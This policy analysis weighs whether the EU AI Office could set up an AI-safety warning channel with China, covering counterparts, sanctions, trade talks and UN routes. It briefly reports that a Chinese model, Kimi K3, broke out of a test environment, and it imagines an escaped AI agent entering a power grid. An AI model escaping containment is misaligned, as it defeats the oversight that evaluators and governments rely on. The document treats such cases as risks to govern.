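Providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, who should consider the software and computing resources around a model as well as the model itself. The chapter requires them to examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, in which a model helps someone distort what people believe or do on a large scale.

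The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories on 9 September 2026, none of them a Chinese company. The American company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that do not sign must show in another way that they comply.

Some Chinese companies have made safety commitments, though none has signed the Code. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, joined an international list of voluntary commitments in 2024, and MiniMax and 01.ai had followed by February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Those commitments carried no penalties, whereas a company that signs the Code tells a regulator with the power to fine it how it intends to comply.

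DeepSeek has not signed the Code but has moved close to it. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy on "systemic risk" that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The list is so similar to the European one that DeepSeek probably had the AI Act in mind. If so, EU officials and DeepSeek's engineers now share a list of subjects, which should make it easier for them to talk whether or not the Chinese government takes part.

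### Who could answer on the Chinese side?

The table compares six possible counterparts for the AI Office. The marks are judgements. "Authority" means the power to speak or act for the Chinese state on frontier AI risk.

| Body | Authority | Technical knowledge | Most suitable subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Yes, for public-facing models | Partly, through specialist bodies | What counts as an incident |
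| CNCERT, the national computer emergency team | Partly, under the Cyberspace Administration | Yes on intrusions, less on models | Warnings about AI-enabled attacks |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Yes, for industry and standards | Yes, through its research institutes | Testing standards |
| Ministry of Commerce | Yes, for technology exports | No | Access to Chinese models |
| CnAISDA | No | Yes | Testing methods |
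| Shanghai AI Laboratory | No | Yes | Test results |

CnAISDA is the easiest of these for the AI Office to approach. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Their experts, some of whom advise the Chinese government, could compare tests for dangerous capabilities with European specialists. But CnAISDA has no regulatory powers, and the AI Office could not be sure that a warning given to CnAISDA would reach the government.

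Such a meeting would also be unequal. The European officials would have the power to fine Chinese companies, and the Chinese researchers would have good reason to say little, particularly if they worked with a company under investigation. The meeting would count as contact between governments only if an official from the Cyberspace Administration or the industry ministry attended.

The Cyberspace Administration has the authority that CnAISDA lacks, and the AI Office could avoid the subject of censorship by limiting talks to incidents and testing. For urgent technical warnings, CNCERT may be a better contact because computer emergency teams routinely exchange details of attacks with foreign colleagues. Its staff would know less about why an AI agent behaved as it did, so the laboratory that built the model would have to be involved.

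The commerce ministry became relevant in October 2026, when it proposed export controls on AI technology. The draft would add 40 technologies to China's control list, banning the export of 14 and requiring a licence for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Until the final rules take effect, companies must register certain transfers of these technologies in advance, including sales and licences to foreigners. The ministry can add other types of transfer.

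Letting the AI Office inspect a model is not obviously one of these transfers, but the commerce ministry could decide that it is. A Chinese company might then face a European demand for access and a Chinese ban on granting it. The Commission and the ministry would have to talk to resolve the conflict, even if neither wanted a dialogue on AI safety.

### Does Europe have anything to trade?

Sceptics can argue that the EU has little to offer because it builds few frontier models. American officials discussing an accident with China can speak about the laboratories that produce the most capable systems, while European officials mostly depend on what foreign companies tell them. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* made this case in May 2026. By then the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without obtaining access, although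 Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it.

Europe's position has improved since then. The Commission has been able to demand access since August, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has obtained advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), which relays a Politico report. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, are also testing Chinese open-weight models. The research centre runs them on its own protected computers and has not negotiated special access with the developers.

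The usual reply to the sceptics is that the EU regulates a market Chinese developers want, and there is some evidence for this. In August 2026 a Shanghai platform that helps local companies expand abroad published *欧盟《人工智能法》合规与风险防控研究报告*, a guide by researchers at the East China University of Political Science and Law to complying with the AI Act. LB.ua reports that a leading German technology company was abandoning the French developer Mistral for Chinese open-source models.

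However, control over access to the EU market gives the Commission only limited power over Chinese developers. Tencent excluded the EU from the licences of several of its Hunyuan models, which suggests that it did not think the market was worth the legal trouble. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the Commission cannot recall the copies. DeepSeek's use rose by 960% worldwide in a year despite restrictions in Western countries, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later*.

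A fine may not deter a developer that earns little money. The maximum for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so any company with a turnover below €500 million faces a maximum of €15 million. European businesses that rely on Chinese models would also suffer if the Commission forced those models off the market.

The Chinese government may value the European market less than Chinese companies do. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the October draft would let the government restrict the overseas deployment of language models it considers "world-leading". Alibaba has already released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. If Beijing decided to keep its best models at home, a threat to exclude them from Europe would have little effect.

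Europe probably has more to gain from offering test results than from threatening to close its market. According to Ding and Anderson, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could break out of one of the institute's test environments. If ENISA or the Joint Research Centre found a similar fault, the Chinese government would have a strong interest in hearing about it before criminals did, and Europeans would want the same kind of warning from China. Europe would need competent testers and enough access to the models for this exchange, but it would not need its own frontier laboratory.

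That argument works best for open-weight models. If more Chinese developers follow Alibaba in releasing models without open weights, European testers will be able to examine less unless they obtain access through the AI Act.

### Confidentiality, independence and military AI

The AI Office is often barred from sharing the information that would be most useful in a channel. Article 78 protects the trade secrets and source code that companies give to the Commission. It allows the Commission to pass confidential information to a foreign regulator only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. As of December 2026, there is no public sign of such an arrangement with China, and it is hard to imagine Anthropic or Mistral accepting one.

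The Office could still discuss testing methods, definitions and published incidents. Findings about open-weight models would be easier to share than most because European researchers can obtain these findings without confidential information from a company. Officials would have to check that a description of a weakness did not teach someone how to exploit it.

Talks could also threaten the independence of enforcement. Chinese officials would ask about investigations into Chinese companies, and they might offer cooperation on safety in return for leniency. The Office is poorly protected against such pressure because it is part of a Commission department and not an independent agency. Commissioner Virkkunen, who oversees its investigations, has told TVN24 and other media that she wants Europe to depend less on American and Chinese models, so Beijing could dismiss a legitimate safety demand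 as protectionism.

The Commission could keep open cases off the agenda and send experts who do not work on them. That separation would be hard to maintain because the evaluation unit has 36 people. Staff from the Joint Research Centre could lead the technical meetings instead, since they test models but do not decide on fines.

The Office has no authority over military AI, because Article 2 of the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. The Office could examine the public version of a DeepSeek model, but it would have no power to ask how the Chinese army used it. If an AI agent got into a European power grid, the Office's experts could explain how it had behaved, but the EEAS and national governments would have to determine who sent it.

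## Does the preference for UN and multilateral routes leave room for bilateral talks?

The Chinese government would have to want the talks, whichever European body hosted them. In public, Chinese officials usually say that AI governance belongs at the UN. Li Song, China's envoy to the UN organisations in Vienna, repeated in April 2026 that China supports the UN as the "main channel", according to Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026). EU leaders also favour multilateral forums. Both preferences are mostly about who should write global rules for AI. They leave room for bilateral talks because a channel for warnings and technical exchange would not write rules. It is less clear that the Chinese government sees a need for such talks with the EU.

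### What China has proposed

President Xi Jinping put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, highlights two of the Initiative's principles in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Countries should respect each other's sovereignty when they deploy AI, and they should develop it as a global public good under the UN so that poorer countries can catch up. Under the Initiative, developers should also keep AI under human control. The Initiative supports UN discussions about an international institution to govern the technology.

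The Chinese government then released an action plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The plan describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind", in the translation carried by Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its safety section calls for risk testing, emergency responses and sharing information about threats. An incident line between two governments would be one way to carry that out, although the plan does not propose one.

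Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the same conference. A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). SESEC counted 37 members by early August, and the Chinese foreign ministry put the number at 38 on 9 November, according to Yicai. Rapporteur's October figure of 28 members besides China covers only the original signatories. Members include Brazil, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa, Belarus, Georgia and Serbia. No EU or G7 country signed in July, according to The Business Times' *Waico*, and none appears on SESEC's longer list.

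As of December 2026, WAICO has only begun to function. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry says China was the first member to ratify. Tatar-inform reports that the Russian government has since accepted it too. The Russian site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the agreement's effective date, but gives the same date for the Russian government's decree and may have confused the two. Members first met in Beijing in November, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

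WAICO would be a poor substitute for a bilateral channel. Its three priorities are building AI skills and access in developing countries, matching AI suppliers with customers, and supporting the UN. China is probably the only member whose companies build models near the frontier, so European delegates could ask only China about them. They would also sit beside Russia and Iran. At the Beijing meeting, an Iranian official accused the United States and Israel of using AI in an attack on a school.

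WAICO's founding agreement allows its decision-making body, the Council, to admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, so the EU could probably follow the work without joining. That might be an easy courtesy to Beijing, but a meeting of 38 governments is the wrong place to discuss a dangerous flaw in a model.

### Why these routes suit Beijing

At the UN, China has the same formal standing as any other state, and its permanent seat on the Security Council gives it more power than most. It does not belong to the G7 or the OECD, where Western governments have done much of their work on AI rules. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said in June 2026 that AI is "not the exclusive preserve of major powers", according to China Daily (2026). Xi made a related complaint in Shanghai on 17 July, when he opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting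 one country's security above that of others, as InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reported. He probably had American limits on chip exports in mind.

China also has many friends at the UN. In Geneva in July 2026, Uruguay spoke for "the Group of 77 and China" (Group of 77, 2026). The group includes more than 130 developing countries. China has worked for their support, and its spokesman Guo Jiakun listed some of this work at a press conference on October 26, 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). In 2024 China promoted a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, founded a "Group of Friends" for the same cause and published an action plan. In his Shanghai speech, Xi added 5,000 places in courses and seminars for developing countries.

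Some of China's multilateral diplomacy also benefits Chinese business. Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, told delegates that digital sovereignty means the right to choose AI products without taking sides, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). Given that choice, a government with little money may well pick a free Chinese model. SESEC likens WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and asks whether members will end up adopting Chinese-led standards.

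In all these settings, delegates discuss development alongside safety. Most governments have no frontier developer to supervise and care more about getting access to the technology. A Chinese delegate asked about dangerous models can truthfully reply that most delegates want to talk about training and computing power.

A dedicated channel with the EU would remove these advantages. With only two delegations and one subject, the Europeans would ask which tests DeepSeek or Moonshot had run before a release. This is a better reason to expect Chinese reluctance than any attachment to the UN itself. But both delegations would have less reason to make speeches in a closed meeting, because there would be no audience to win over.

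### The first Global Dialogue in Geneva

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel in August 2025, and limited both to non-military AI. Secretary-General António Guterres launched the Dialogue the following month. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems* reports him saying that it would complement work in the OECD, the G7 and regional organisations. El Salvador and Estonia, an EU member, chaired the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200 people, with representatives of over 170 countries.

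A meeting of that size can help governments agree on common terms and hear the same evidence, but nobody could use it to pass on a confidential warning. When Guterres called the 40-member scientific panel the world's "early warning system", he was describing expert assessments of emerging problems. Those take months to prepare, while a government that had lost track of an AI agent would need an answer within hours.

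Roberto Viola, speaking for the EU, came fairly close to the subject of a channel. According to the EEAS text, he told delegates that frontier AI was reaching capabilities that had been unimaginable months or even weeks before, and that recent events had shown the importance of "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness". He did not propose a mechanism or mention biological weapons or a loss of human control. His statement gave more space to children's safety.

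No severe risk appears in the Chinese ministry's summary of Jia's remarks. This is weak evidence of indifference, because Jia was speaking on the theme of "Bridging AI Divides". Speeches by more senior figures in the same few months are a fairer comparison.

| Subject | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | Viola: AI could become a weapon for finding weaknesses in power grids | Li Qiang: "technological runaway"; Xi: governments need to be more aware of the risks |
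| Human control | Costa: people must always stay in control and set a safe pace of development | Xi: AI must stay under human control |
| The UN's role | Costa: a "central role" in setting global standards | Li Song and Jia: the "main channel" for governance |

António Costa, the president of the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet, made his remarks at the UN General Assembly in September. ABC Color's *Presidente del Consejo Europeo pide en la ONU* (2026) reports what he said about control, and The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* reports what he said about standards.

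The two sides use almost the same words on human control. Costa went further by referring to a safe pace of development, which implies that someone may have to slow down. Xi did not go that far in the reported parts of his speech. The two sides disagree mainly about how the UN should work. Viola wanted companies and civil society in the discussion, a scientific panel free of outside pressure, and rules grounded in human rights law, while Jia stressed sovereignty. Officials could agree on whom to call after an accident without first settling this disagreement, which could last for years at the UN.

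### Brussels and the Dublin meeting

The EU also tends to work through large groups. In May 2026 it ratified the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. In September it launched Partners for Multilateralism with Australia, Barbados, Brazil, Canada, India and Kenya to support the UN and similar bodies. It has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, according to Interfax.

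China belongs to none of these groups, but Brazil and Kenya belong to both the EU's new partnership and WAICO.

On 13 November 2026 the EU's national leaders met informally in Dublin for their first in-depth discussion of AI, according to The Brussels Times. Costa had invited two outside guests, Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI. For the conversation with Hinton, Costa asked in his letter of invitation how Europe could contribute to international cooperation on the safety of advanced AI, as dnoticias.pt's *Líderes reúnem-se na próxima semana em Dublin para debater Inteligência Artificial* (2026) reported. The conversation with Mensch was to cover competitiveness, investment and Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers.

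The meeting was private, so accounts of Hinton's appeal come from the politicians who heard it. Irish premier Micheál Martin said Hinton argued strongly for global governance and regulation, while stressing that he was a scientist, not a policy expert. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen recalled that Hinton warned about "runaway AI" and compared AI with medicines, which companies must test thoroughly before selling. She also said he wanted Europe to be "the one who initiates a global governance around AI", according to LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*.

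Costa proposed that the EU press the subject in existing forums, naming the G7, the G20 and the UN, and argued that its experience with the AI Act would help it shape international standards (InfoCom, 2026). The leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen in eastern Belgium.

None of these accounts mentions talks with China. Still, China belongs to two of the three forums Costa named, and Hinton's appeal would be hard to act on without it. A system of global governance that left out the second-largest producer of frontier models would not be global in the way safety requires. If EU leaders take up the idea in February, someone will have to find out what Beijing would accept, and direct talks would do that faster than a speech in Geneva.

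### Would a preference for the UN lead China to refuse?

A sceptic could argue that China would turn down a bilateral channel with the EU because it prefers to address AI through the UN, and a government that prefers the UN for a subject will not handle it bilaterally.

China's preference for UN and multilateral routes is real, but less strict than its slogans suggest. Calling the UN the "main" channel implies that there are others. Beijing has founded an AI organisation, WAICO, outside the UN system, and its foreign ministry said in 2025 that it expected WAICO and the UN's Global Dialogue to reinforce each other (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). If a body with 38 members can support the UN's work, bilateral talks presumably can too.

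China's conduct in 2026 shows that its preference for the UN leaves room for bilateral talks. In September it agreed to an AI dialogue with the United States, three months after Mao had said that AI was not just for the major powers, and it has held official discussions on AI with Britain and France. In November its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, publicly invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The two countries had already agreed to their dialogue by then, so Beijing cannot have made WAICO membership a condition for it. The EU could reasonably expect the same treatment.

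China regularly declares its loyalty to the World Trade Organization, yet it agreed to bilateral trade consultations with the Commission. Chen (2026) reports in *China, EU key forces in upholding multilateral trade* that ministers had met twice by the end of October and reached 16 points of consensus. Mao described this kind of contact as "equal-footed dialogue" in Global Times' *China, EU trade chiefs meet in Beijing*. So Beijing can accept a bilateral format without feeling that it has lost the equal standing it has at the UN.

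The sceptic's conclusion does not follow, but it could still be true for another reason. China talks to Washington about AI because American companies build the strongest models and because an accident between the two countries could turn into a military crisis. It talks to Brussels about trade because it sells a great deal to Europe. Both motives are weaker when it comes to talking to the EU about frontier AI. Beijing reportedly offered a WAICO seat in October, which suggests that it then valued European approval of the organisation more than private technical talks.

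Nobody is known to have tested Chinese willingness directly, and a specific, modest proposal would reveal more than further study of Chinese speeches.

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Developing countries could see a private EU–China arrangement as the start of such governance, and China would not want to lose their goodwill. This objection would be strong if the two sides negotiated rules for everybody else, but it is much weaker against a warning line, which places no duties on other countries and may protect them as well. The EU and China could also publish the channel's existence and terms while keeping the messages secret.

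### Three ways to arrange it

The EU could decide to hold no bilateral talks and rely on the UN, on the AI Act's incident reports and on whatever Washington passed on from its own dialogue with Beijing. This costs nothing, avoids leaks and quarrels with the United States, and leaves the AI Office's small staff free to supervise companies. It may be good enough for comparing principles and scientific evidence, but it would work badly in an emergency. European officials would have to go through embassies or ask for a call between foreign-policy chiefs, and the people on the call might have no technical staff ready and no agreed definition of an incident. The EU would also depend on an American government that might have its own reasons to keep quiet.

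A second possibility is bilateral talks that prepare positions for the UN. Before the next Global Dialogue, due in New York in 2027, European and Chinese officials could try to agree on a definition of a serious AI incident and submit it to all members as a working paper. The trade talks already work this way on reform of the World Trade Organization. This would fit both sides' public positions, and neither could easily accuse the other of bypassing the UN.

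The weakness of tying bilateral talks to a UN meeting is that negotiators have reason to keep UN texts vague. The officials might spend their time on sovereignty, human rights and aid for developing countries, since delegations fight over the wording on those subjects. Diplomats would probably lead the work, and little of it would require anyone who had tested a model. The talks could also lapse once the UN meeting ended. To be useful in a crisis, the group would need a second task from the start, such as exchanging the names of contact points and checking once a year that they still answered.

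The third arrangement, talks held beside UN meetings, would be the easiest to start. Both sides already send delegations to Geneva and New York, and the UN sets the dates. The talks would be less likely to be cancelled over a trade dispute, because the officials would be there anyway. The two sides also wouldn't have to decide who visits whom, which has been a point of contention for their summits. Private conversations of this kind already take place. Xiao (2026), in *China's vision for global AI governance*, mentions several closed-door policy dialogues she attended during the Geneva week in July, although these were not a channel between governments.

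The Cold War offers an encouraging precedent for holding bilateral talks alongside multilateral ones. In June 1963, American and Soviet diplomats signed the Washington-Moscow hotline agreement in Geneva, where they were attending an 18-nation disarmament conference endorsed by the UN. Negotiations at the conference later produced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The conference gave the two governments a place to meet, and the hotline gave them a direct way to communicate in a crisis, which a conference could not provide.

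But side meetings would happen only once or twice a year, and UN sessions often bring together the wrong people. Viola's department includes the AI Office, so he could bring specialists. China would have to send someone from the Cyberspace Administration or a testing laboratory along with its diplomats. Until both sides had named permanent contacts and given them a mandate, the meetings would remain conversations that either side could drop without notice.

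The EU could combine the last two arrangements by holding a first side meeting in 2027 to discuss only a common definition of an incident for the UN and a list of contacts for the two sides' own use. Alden Biesen is an informal retreat, so the leaders would probably take no formal decision there, but their informal support would be enough for the Commission and the EEAS to ask Beijing whether it was interested.

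## Do the Russia sanctions and trade disputes rule out a channel?

Sanctions and trade disputes make a channel harder to start, but they do not rule it out. Since July 2025 the EU and China have penalised each other's companies several times and kept negotiating, sometimes within days. But both had strong economic reasons to keep negotiating, which they would not have in talks on frontier AI.

### How EU sanctions reach Chinese companies

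The EU has not imposed sanctions on China as a country over the war in Ukraine. It lists individual companies in mainland China and Hong Kong that, in its view, supply Russia's arms industry or help Russia evade restrictions. All 27 governments must agree to each package. They use three main measures:

- An asset freeze blocks whatever a listed company or person owns in the EU, and Europeans may not provide them with money or other economic resources. Listed individuals cannot enter the EU either.
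- Export restrictions stop Europeans from supplying a listed company with dual-use goods, certain advanced technology or related assistance and services, as White & Case's *EU adopts 21st sanctions package against Russia* explains.
- A transaction ban forbids Europeans to do business with a listed bank, port or trader.

Most of the Chinese companies in recent EU sanctions packages face export restrictions. The 18th package, adopted on 18 July 2025, put seven companies in China and Hong Kong on the export restriction list, according to EUbusiness. It also targeted three Chinese sellers of goods used on the battlefield and banned transactions with two small banks in Chinese towns near the Russian border. The 19th package added 12 companies to the export restriction list in October 2025.

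In April 2026 the EU's 20th sanctions package added 28 companies outside Russia, some of them Chinese, but the European Commission (2026) gave no separate figure for China. The EU also used its Belarus sanctions against a Chinese state-owned company for the first time, over the production of military goods (EEAS, *Russian energy revenues, trade, crypto and military industries targeted in 20th round*). On 23 July 2026 the 21st package added 14 more companies to the export list, four of them in Hong Kong (European Commission, *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia*, 2026). The law firm Steptoe found one China-based entity among those whose assets that package froze.

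The EU's 18th, 19th and 21st sanctions packages put 33 Chinese and Hong Kong companies under export restrictions. The total is higher because it also includes the Chinese companies among the 28 listed in April and those named in earlier packages.

The Commission proposed a 22nd sanctions package on 23 November 2026. It would cut about 60 Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system for international payments, and penalise third countries that help Russia evade sanctions, according to Xinhua's *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia* (2026). Xinhua did not report whether any Chinese companies are on the proposed lists. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine government welcomes newly proposed EU sanctions package*, national ambassadors were due to start discussing the package on 25 November, and some supporters hoped for approval before the end of the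 year. As of early December, there was no public sign that it had been adopted.

Some escalations against Russia do not affect China. On 12 October 2026 the EU froze the assets of 1,569 companies and executives in its largest single round against Russia's arms industry. The EU chose the companies from a list the Russian government had drawn up, according to Crowell & Moring's *EU Adds Nearly 1,600 Russia Sanctions Listings, Targeting Defense Supply Chains* (2026).

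### How China has retaliated

China responded to the 21st package the next day by putting 14 European organisations on its export control list, including the Czech truck maker Tatra and the French drone manufacturer Cavok UAS. Chinese companies may no longer send these organisations dual-use items, and foreign companies may not supply them with such items made in China, as AP (2026) reported. China's mission to the EU also lodged a protest and told Brussels to "immediately correct its wrongdoing", according to Global Times' *China rejects EU's blame-shifting on Ukraine crisis, opposes sanctions on Chinese firms* (2026).

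The commerce ministry had responded similarly in August 2025, when it imposed measures on two Lithuanian banks after the EU's ban on two Chinese ones. Both times, the number of European organisations it targeted matched the number of Chinese ones the EU had targeted, and the penalties were similar. Such retaliation lets Beijing show that it has responded without widening the dispute. Beijing is not known to have cancelled a meeting with the EU in either case.

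### Three ways sanctions could block AI talks

Beijing could cancel meetings in protest, member states could refuse to make a friendly gesture towards China, or sanctions could prevent the right people from attending.

The risk from member states is mostly political. A meeting of experts with no signed text would probably not need a vote in the Council, but the Commission would hesitate to proceed if Poland or Lithuania objected openly. Their governments could reasonably ask why the EU was offering China a new forum while Chinese companies were still supplying parts for Russian drones. A list of emergency contacts would be easier to defend against that objection than a ceremony with ministers. Strong support for Ukraine does not seem to prevent contact on AI, since Denmark, Sweden and Finland all provide it and, by China's account, agreed in July 2026 to strengthen dialogue with China on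 AI governance.

The EU's announcements and the news reports on them do not name CnAISDA, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory or DeepSeek, all likely participants, among the sanctioned organisations. The Chinese companies they do name are in other lines of business, such as a maker of lubricant additives included in a June 2026 round, according to The Brussels Times' *EU escalates sanctions on Russia as oil shipping, drone makers, propaganda targeted*. A likely participant could still be under sanctions, because the announcements name only a few companies and leave the rest to legal annexes. The organisers would have to check each institution against the current annexes before inviting it.

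Even a listed institute might still be able to take part. If it were under export restrictions, its researchers could still travel and talk, but the Europeans would have to avoid giving it controlled technology or helping it use such technology. An asset freeze would be more awkward because European hosts could not pay the institute's travel costs. Any listed individual would also need an exemption to enter the EU. A video call or a meeting in China would avoid both problems. A transaction ban on a Chinese bank would hardly matter, since the channel would not need to move money.

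Chinese sanctions can exclude Europeans too. In March 2021 the EU sanctioned Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang, and Beijing retaliated against members of the European Parliament and the Mercator Institute for China Studies, where Arcesati works. The Parliament then stopped work on an EU–China investment agreement concluded in principle months earlier. The case shows that compartmentalisation can fail. But the agreement was particularly exposed because it needed the consent of a parliament with members under sanctions. A technical channel would not need the Parliament's consent.

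### Talks that continued during disputes

Climate talks continued in July 2025 despite new sanctions. First Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang and Teresa Ribera, an executive vice-president of the Commission, chaired the environment and climate dialogue in Beijing on 14 July, according to the EU Delegation to China. Four days later the EU adopted its 18th sanctions package, which included the ban on the two Chinese banks. On 24 July EU and Chinese leaders issued a joint statement on climate change, the first statement from an EU–China summit in the 2020s.

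The export control dialogue is a harder test because it deals with dual-use goods, which many of the sanctions also cover. Fakti.bg reported that the head of the Chinese commerce ministry's export control bureau and a deputy director-general from the Commission's trade department chaired the second meeting of the upgraded dialogue in Beijing. By June 2026 the two sides were crediting the dialogue with "positive results" on rare earths, according to MOFCOM's *Joint press statement of the China-EU Trade and Investment Consultations (TIC)* (2026). European manufacturers need these metals for motors and electronics, and China licenses their export.

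In October the EU and China went further and agreed to warn each other before putting companies on their export control lists, as The Brussels Times (2026) reported. A Chinese official also spoke of "reciprocal delisting", according to Global Times' *China, EU demonstrate willingness and wisdom to resolve trade differences through dialogue*, but the joint statement does not use the word "reciprocal". It is unclear whether the promised warning covers Russia sanctions as well as ordinary export controls. The 22nd package will be an early test if it includes Chinese companies. The EU would have good reason not to announce an asset freeze in advance, since the company could then move its money.

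Šefčovič and Wang launched the Trade and Investment Consultations and their four workstreams in Brussels on 29 June 2026, two days after a direct threat from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The account wrote that China could cope with worse economic relations with the EU, "even to the point of a freeze", according to The Straits Times' *China, EU turn to dialogue in pragmatic bid to manage deepening tensions*.

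The 21st package and China's retaliation followed within a month, but preparations for the next meeting continued. On 30 July, six days after listing the 14 European organisations, the commerce ministry said the two teams had held more than 20 consultations since the launch, according to Xinhua's *China, EU to hold second trade consultation mechanism meeting this autumn* (2026). The ministers met again in Beijing on 8 and 9 October. They reached an understanding on hybrid cars, and China agreed to keep a fast track for rare-earth licences. The ministers plan a video meeting in January 2027 and a third full meeting in March.

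The financial dialogue also met in November on the very day the Commission proposed the 22nd package.

### Would AI talks be as durable?

Both sides would have lost money quickly if the trade talks had failed. China ran a €360.6 billion trade surplus with the EU in 2025, and it needs European customers more as the American market becomes harder to enter. European factories depend on Chinese rare earths. Wang Yiwei, a former Chinese diplomat at Renmin University, told The Straits Times that the two sides were buying time because their interests were too opposed for a final settlement.

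Neither government would suffer a similar immediate loss from cancelling a meeting on frontier AI. Such a meeting would lower the chance of an accident that may never happen, and much of the benefit would go to countries that did not attend. No exporter would complain to a minister about the cancellation. Each government could also hope to learn about a serious incident from the press, a company or the US government.

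Climate is a closer comparison, since the benefits of cutting emissions are also shared and slow to arrive. But climate officials meet at the UN negotiations, and AI is part of the dispute over technology in a way that climate policy is not. Wang Yiwei lists AI with semiconductors among the sensitive subjects in the export control talks.

China's record with the United States shows that talks on shared dangers can be among the first it suspends when relations worsen. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. China may have chosen these talks partly because suspending them did it little immediate harm.

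Supporters of a channel can reply that a small technical group would also be much easier to maintain than trade talks, since it would need only a few officials, some experts and perhaps two video calls a year. Neither side would have to lower a tariff or open a market, so no domestic industry would have a reason to oppose it. Ministers could let it continue through a dispute without appearing to have made a concession.

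The reply is a good argument for starting a channel but a weaker one for expecting it to last, because an arrangement that requires little commitment is easy to abandon. Keeping the channel quiet would help somewhat, since a government that suspends talks in protest usually wants people to notice, and few would notice the end of a working group they had never heard of. But obscurity offers limited protection, as Beijing's August 2022 announcement also covered low-profile cooperation on drugs and cross-border crime.

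The channel would be more likely to last if both sides regularly got something useful from it, such as warnings about faults in open-weight models. Officials who had used a warning to fix a real problem could cite that when arguing against suspension, rather than only a promise of future safety.

China may also try to move the talks towards business. Its commerce ministry said after the June round that the two sides would pursue closer cooperation on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, EU to hold second meeting of trade, investment consultation mechanism* (2026). In October, a ministry official again named AI as a promising field. Neither joint statement mentions AI. If AI safety became part of a wider commercial bargain, a dispute over chemicals or electric cars could stop the safety talks too.

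### What could suspend a channel

Another package that lists a dozen little-known Chinese suppliers would probably bring a protest and matching retaliation, and might delay a meeting by a few weeks. These events would be more dangerous, roughly in order of how likely they are to lead to a suspension:

- A senior EU leader visits Taiwan, or the EU takes another step that Beijing regards as support for Taiwanese independence. The American cases suggest that China would then look for talks to suspend.
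- The EU sanctions a major Chinese bank, a leading AI company or an institute that takes part in the channel. China could no longer treat the sanctions as a dispute about minor suppliers.
- European governments publicly blame the Chinese state for a damaging cyberattack, especially one that used AI. In this case the Europeans might be the ones to suspend the talks.
- Evidence emerges that China has supplied Russia with complete weapons. Member states close to Russia would then find it very hard to accept any new cooperation.
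- The trade consultations collapse. In late October 2026 the commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" if the EU insisted on discriminatory restrictions, after reports that Brussels might extend the understanding on hybrid cars to sectors such as chemicals, according to 闫 (2026), in *China to take all necessary measures should EU impose discriminatory trade restrictions*.

This order is a judgement about how each event would affect the channel, regardless of how likely it is. A trade dispute is much more likely in 2027 than a visit to Taiwan by the Commission president.

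### Design choices that would help

The most important choice is to separate emergency messages from meetings. The founding text could state that the contact points stay open even if either side suspends the talks. A government could then cancel a meeting in protest and still receive a warning about an escaped AI agent. Regular tests would show whether both sides were keeping their contact points open.

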